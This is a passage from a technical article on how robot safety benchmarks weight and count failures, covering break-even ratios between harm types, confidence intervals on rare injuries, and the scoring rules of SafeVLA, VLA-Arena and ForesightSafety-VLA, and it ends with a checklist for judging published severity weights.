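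With more than two policies, the engineer can report how often the top policy changes as the weights vary. Fan and colleagues did this for *SafeVLA-Bench*, although they varied the safety limits rather than severity weights. They rescored the same rollouts with limits between half and two and a half times the original ones. The top policy stayed the same in 72 of 90 comparisons, or 80%. But in 33 of the 90, the new limits didn't change any score, so the top policy couldn't have changed. In the other 57, it stayed the same in 39, or 68%. Halving the force limits had the largest effect, reversing the safety ranking of more than a fifth of policy pairs.

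Published totals often leave out the counts that such a check needs. The first version of *SafeVLA* was more helpful, because Zhang and colleagues separated collisions that could damage the robot from disturbances to objects. These are the average costs when the robot had to pick something up:

| Training | Robot cost | Object cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 5.526 | 1.550 | 7.076 |
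| Task success with a fixed safety penalty | 7.216 | 0.280 | 7.496 |
| *SafeVLA* | 0.246 | 0.126 | 0.372 |

With equal weights, the policy trained with a penalty looks slightly less safe than the one trained without it. The penalty reduced the object cost by 1.27, but the robot cost was 1.69 higher, so the break-even ratio is 1.69/1.27, or about 1.33. The penalised policy is therefore safer if disturbing an object is more than 1.33 times as bad as a robot collision. *SafeVLA* has the lowest cost in both columns, so it comes first whatever the weights. The later version of the paper reports only the totals, which aren't enough to work out how the ranking depends on the weights.

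### Uncertain counts

P bruised nobody in 100 rollouts, but its true bruise rate may not be zero. A policy that bruises somebody in 3 per cent of rollouts would bruise nobody in 100 rollouts about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05. The 95 per cent upper limit on P's bruise rate is therefore about 3 per cent. For n rollouts without a bruise, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 rollouts without a bruise.

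Q's bruise rate is uncertain too. Two bruises in 100 rollouts give a 95 per cent Wilson interval from 0.6 to 7 per cent. If the two policies were equally likely to bruise people, there would be about a one in four chance that both bruises fell in Q's rollouts. The tests are therefore weak evidence that Q bruises more people, although they leave little doubt that P bumps more cupboards.

This makes the break-even ratio uncertain too. The ratio is 36 divided by the number of extra bruises Q causes per hundred rollouts, and the 95 per cent interval for that number runs from about −2 to 7. With 7 extra bruises, the ratio falls to about 5. If Q causes no extra bruises, there is no break-even ratio, and Q is safer whatever weight a bruise is given.

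Even if the engineer knew the weight, the ranking could change from one test to the next. Suppose P never bruises anyone, Q's true bruise rate is exactly 2 per cent, and the bump counts stay at 38 for P and 2 for Q. If the engineer repeated the test many times, Q would have the lower total in 86 per cent of the tests with a ratio of 10.7, in 40 per cent with a ratio of 20, and in 13 per cent with a ratio of 43.

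The engineer could estimate such percentages by resampling the recorded rollouts. But none of P's rollouts contains a bruise, so resampling will never produce one, and the engineer needs to calculate the upper limit of 3 per cent on P's bruise rate separately. With a ratio of 20, a bruise rate of 3 per cent would add 60 to P's total of 38.

Tests on real robots are often smaller than this. In a pilot with a real arm, Fan and colleagues found that 4 of 26 successful rollouts were unsafe. The Wilson interval for that share is 6 to 34 per cent.

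A short report on the kitchen might read:

> In 100 rollouts each, P had 38 bumps and no bruises, and Q had 2 bumps and 2 bruises. On these counts, P is safer if a bruise is more than 18 times as bad as a bump. Our estimates of that ratio run from 4 to 43, so we do not rank the two policies. P's true bruise rate could be as high as 3 per cent, so we cannot conclude from these tests that Q bruises more people than P.

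### Cumulative cost in SafeVLA and VLA-Arena

*SafeVLA* assigns a cost of 1 to each violation, a value the researchers chose without using people's judgments of severity. In the first version, the object cost at each time step was 1 if one object moved and 2 if two or more did, so knocking over six glasses at once had the same cost as knocking over two.

Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20 per cent of the cost of a policy trained only for task success, so it doesn't come from a judgment about acceptable harm either. If that policy's cost had been twice as high, the budget would have been twice as large.

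Their main result is an average reduction in cumulative cost of 83.58 per cent compared with that policy. The cost falls whatever the weights, but the size of the reduction depends on them. On the navigation task, the robot cost fell by 86 per cent and the object cost by 53 per cent, so a weighted total could fall by anything between those figures. With equal weights, the reduction is close to 86 per cent because nearly all the violations were robot collisions.

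Several of the same researchers also built *VLA-Arena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 170 simulated tasks. Five groups of tasks test whether robots can avoid fragile obstacles, hold dangerous tools by the handle, keep away from hazards such as a lit candle, carry containers without spilling, and dodge moving objects. Each task's definition includes safety constraints, and a cost for violating them accumulates over the rollout. *VLA-Arena* reports this cost separately for each group, which avoids having to weight a spill against a burn.

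Zhang and colleagues also report success rates, which a reader needs to interpret the costs. As the grasping tasks got harder, the average cost for one model, π₀, rose from 3.5 to 16.4 and then fell to 0.5. Its success rate fell from 84 per cent to 8 per cent and then to zero, so the low cost on the hardest tasks is little evidence of skill. They conclude that none of the six models they tested was both highly capable and very safe.

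*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from the *SafeVLA* tasks. Three methods controlled a robot searching for an apple. One ended the episode early at a cost of 3, one reached the apple at a cost of 11, and one failed at a cost of 23. Ranking them by cost alone would give first place to the method that ended the episode early.

### The worst violation in SafeVLA-Bench

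Cumulative cost can't distinguish a light touch from a hard blow if both count as one violation. *SafeVLA-Bench* addresses this with a severity index. The index builds on the benchmark's 0-to-1 score for overshooting a limit, called the depth:

depth = min(1, excess over the limit / (severe value − limit)).

The severe value is twice the limit, so if the limit is 200 newtons, a contact of 300 newtons has a depth of 0.5. A rollout's score is the depth of its worst violation, and safe rollouts score 0. The index is the average score over all rollouts.

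The limits and severe values come from safety standards, hardware specifications and rules of thumb, such as how far a cup can tilt before it spills. Nobody was asked how bad the violations are. The index also has weights built into its form. Ten violations at full depth score the same as one, and a rollout in which the robot's arm touches itself automatically scores 1, the same as a rollout with a 400-newton impact.

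The index can still show differences that a simple count would miss. In the simulated kitchen, π₀ had the lowest share of successful but unsafe rollouts among the nine policies, at 12.3 per cent, largely because it had few successes. Yet it had the worst severity index, at 0.318, compared with 0.195 for a newer version, π₀.₅. In total, 56 per cent of π₀'s rollouts were unsafe, against 49 per cent of π₀.₅'s. Dividing each index by the share of unsafe rollouts gives an average depth of 0.57 for π₀'s unsafe rollouts and 0.40 for π₀.₅'s.

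### Four outcomes and a discount in ForesightSafety-VLA

Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, sort every rollout into one of four outcomes, depending on whether the robot finished the task and whether it broke a safety limit. These are the results for the four policies they report in full:

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Discounted success score |
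|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 0.35 |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 0.22 |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 0.16 |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 0.12 |

The table shows that a less capable robot is not necessarily more cautious. ACT failed more often than OpenVLA-oft, and more than half of its failures were unsafe, compared with 29 per cent of OpenVLA-oft's.

The benchmark also has a cumulative cost, which starts to build up when the robot comes close to a limit. The cost has a weight for each type of hazard, such as force or heat, but Lyu and colleagues don't state the values or mention any human judgments behind them, so readers can't tell how much a burn counts relative to a collision. OpenVLA-oft had a lower cost than ACT in all five groups of tasks, so that comparison doesn't depend on how the groups are weighted.

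The discounted success score gives each safe success a credit of e^(−λc), where c is the rollout's cost per time step, and every other rollout a credit of 0. With λ = 1, as in the paper, a cost of 0.18 reduces the credit by about 16 per cent. The choice of λ is another judgment built into the score, since it determines how much a near miss reduces the credit for a success.

The zeros matter more because a robot that stops safely without finishing gets the same credit as one that injures somebody and then fails. The four outcomes are more informative than the score because they distinguish these cases.

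Most of these scoring rules would favour Q in the kitchen. Suppose both policies always finish the task, every failure happens in a different rollout, and a bump counts as a violation. Equal counting favours Q, as does the share of safe successes, which is 62 per cent for P and 96 per cent for Q. If a bruise has a depth of 1, the severity index favours P only when the average bump has a depth below 1/18. The cumulative cost in *ForesightSafety-VLA* could also favour P, but only if the weight on bruises is large enough.

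### A single number or separate limits

Training is the main practical reason to combine failures into one number. *SafeDojo* (2026), for example, improves a policy using safety costs that a video model predicts for the policy's actions. Training still uses a sum when each kind of failure has its own limit, because the usual algorithm weights each cost by a multiplier and adds the results at every update.

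The other reason is to choose between policies. Without weights, one policy is clearly safer than another only if it is no worse on any kind of failure. If the counts for different kinds of failure were unrelated, half of all pairs of policies could be ranked this way when there are two kinds of failure, but fewer than 1 per cent when there are eight. The share is probably higher for real policies, because those with few failures of one kind often have few of other kinds, but many pairs will still be unranked when the list of failures is long.

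The objection to a single score is that a robot can make up for a serious injury by avoiding enough trivial damage. Tayal and Nambi also argue that limiting the average cumulative cost often leaves some violations in place or makes the robot too cautious. Their method pursues the task only where the robot seems able to stay safe, and otherwise trains it to recover. *VLSA* (2025) enforces explicit constraints while the robot runs, on the grounds that a penalty during training leaves safety dependent on a model's probabilistic outputs. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) sets explicit boundaries and force limits, and counts a rollout as a success only if it is safe.

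These are good reasons to set limits on failures that nobody should accept in exchange for fewer scratches. But limits don't remove the need for a summary, and Tayal and Nambi themselves report an average reduction of 57 per cent in cumulative cost.

Checking a limit also requires reliable counts. Suppose the engineer allows at most one bruise per hundred rollouts. Q's two bruises don't prove a breach, because its interval includes 1 per cent. P had no bruises, but its true rate could still be 3 per cent, so the engineer would need about 300 rollouts without a bruise to show that P is within the limit.

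A strict priority order, as in a rulebook, is even more sensitive to chance. It would rank P above Q because of two bruises, which could be bad luck in a sample of 100 rollouts, and ignore the clear difference in bumps. For the kitchen, it is probably best to set limits on serious injuries, test them with far more rollouts, and use a weighted sum for everything else.

### A checklist for published weights

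1. Does the publication give the number of rollouts and the raw count for each kind of failure? It should also state whether a long contact counts once or at every time step.
2. Who judged severity, and what exactly did they compare? A safety standard can justify a force limit without showing how bad it is to exceed it.
3. What fixes the zero of the scale?
4. What is the largest ratio the method could have produced, and is it above the break-even ratio?
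5. Do the weights of the worst failures come from people's answers, or from a regulariser, an assumed margin or a cap?
6. How much did the judges disagree, and did the researchers choose how to average their answers before seeing them?
7. At what ratio does the ranking reverse, and is that ratio within the plausible range? A reader who has the counts can calculate the break-even ratio even if the researchers didn't.
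8. Could another test of the same length reverse the ranking, especially if it depends on only two or three serious failures?
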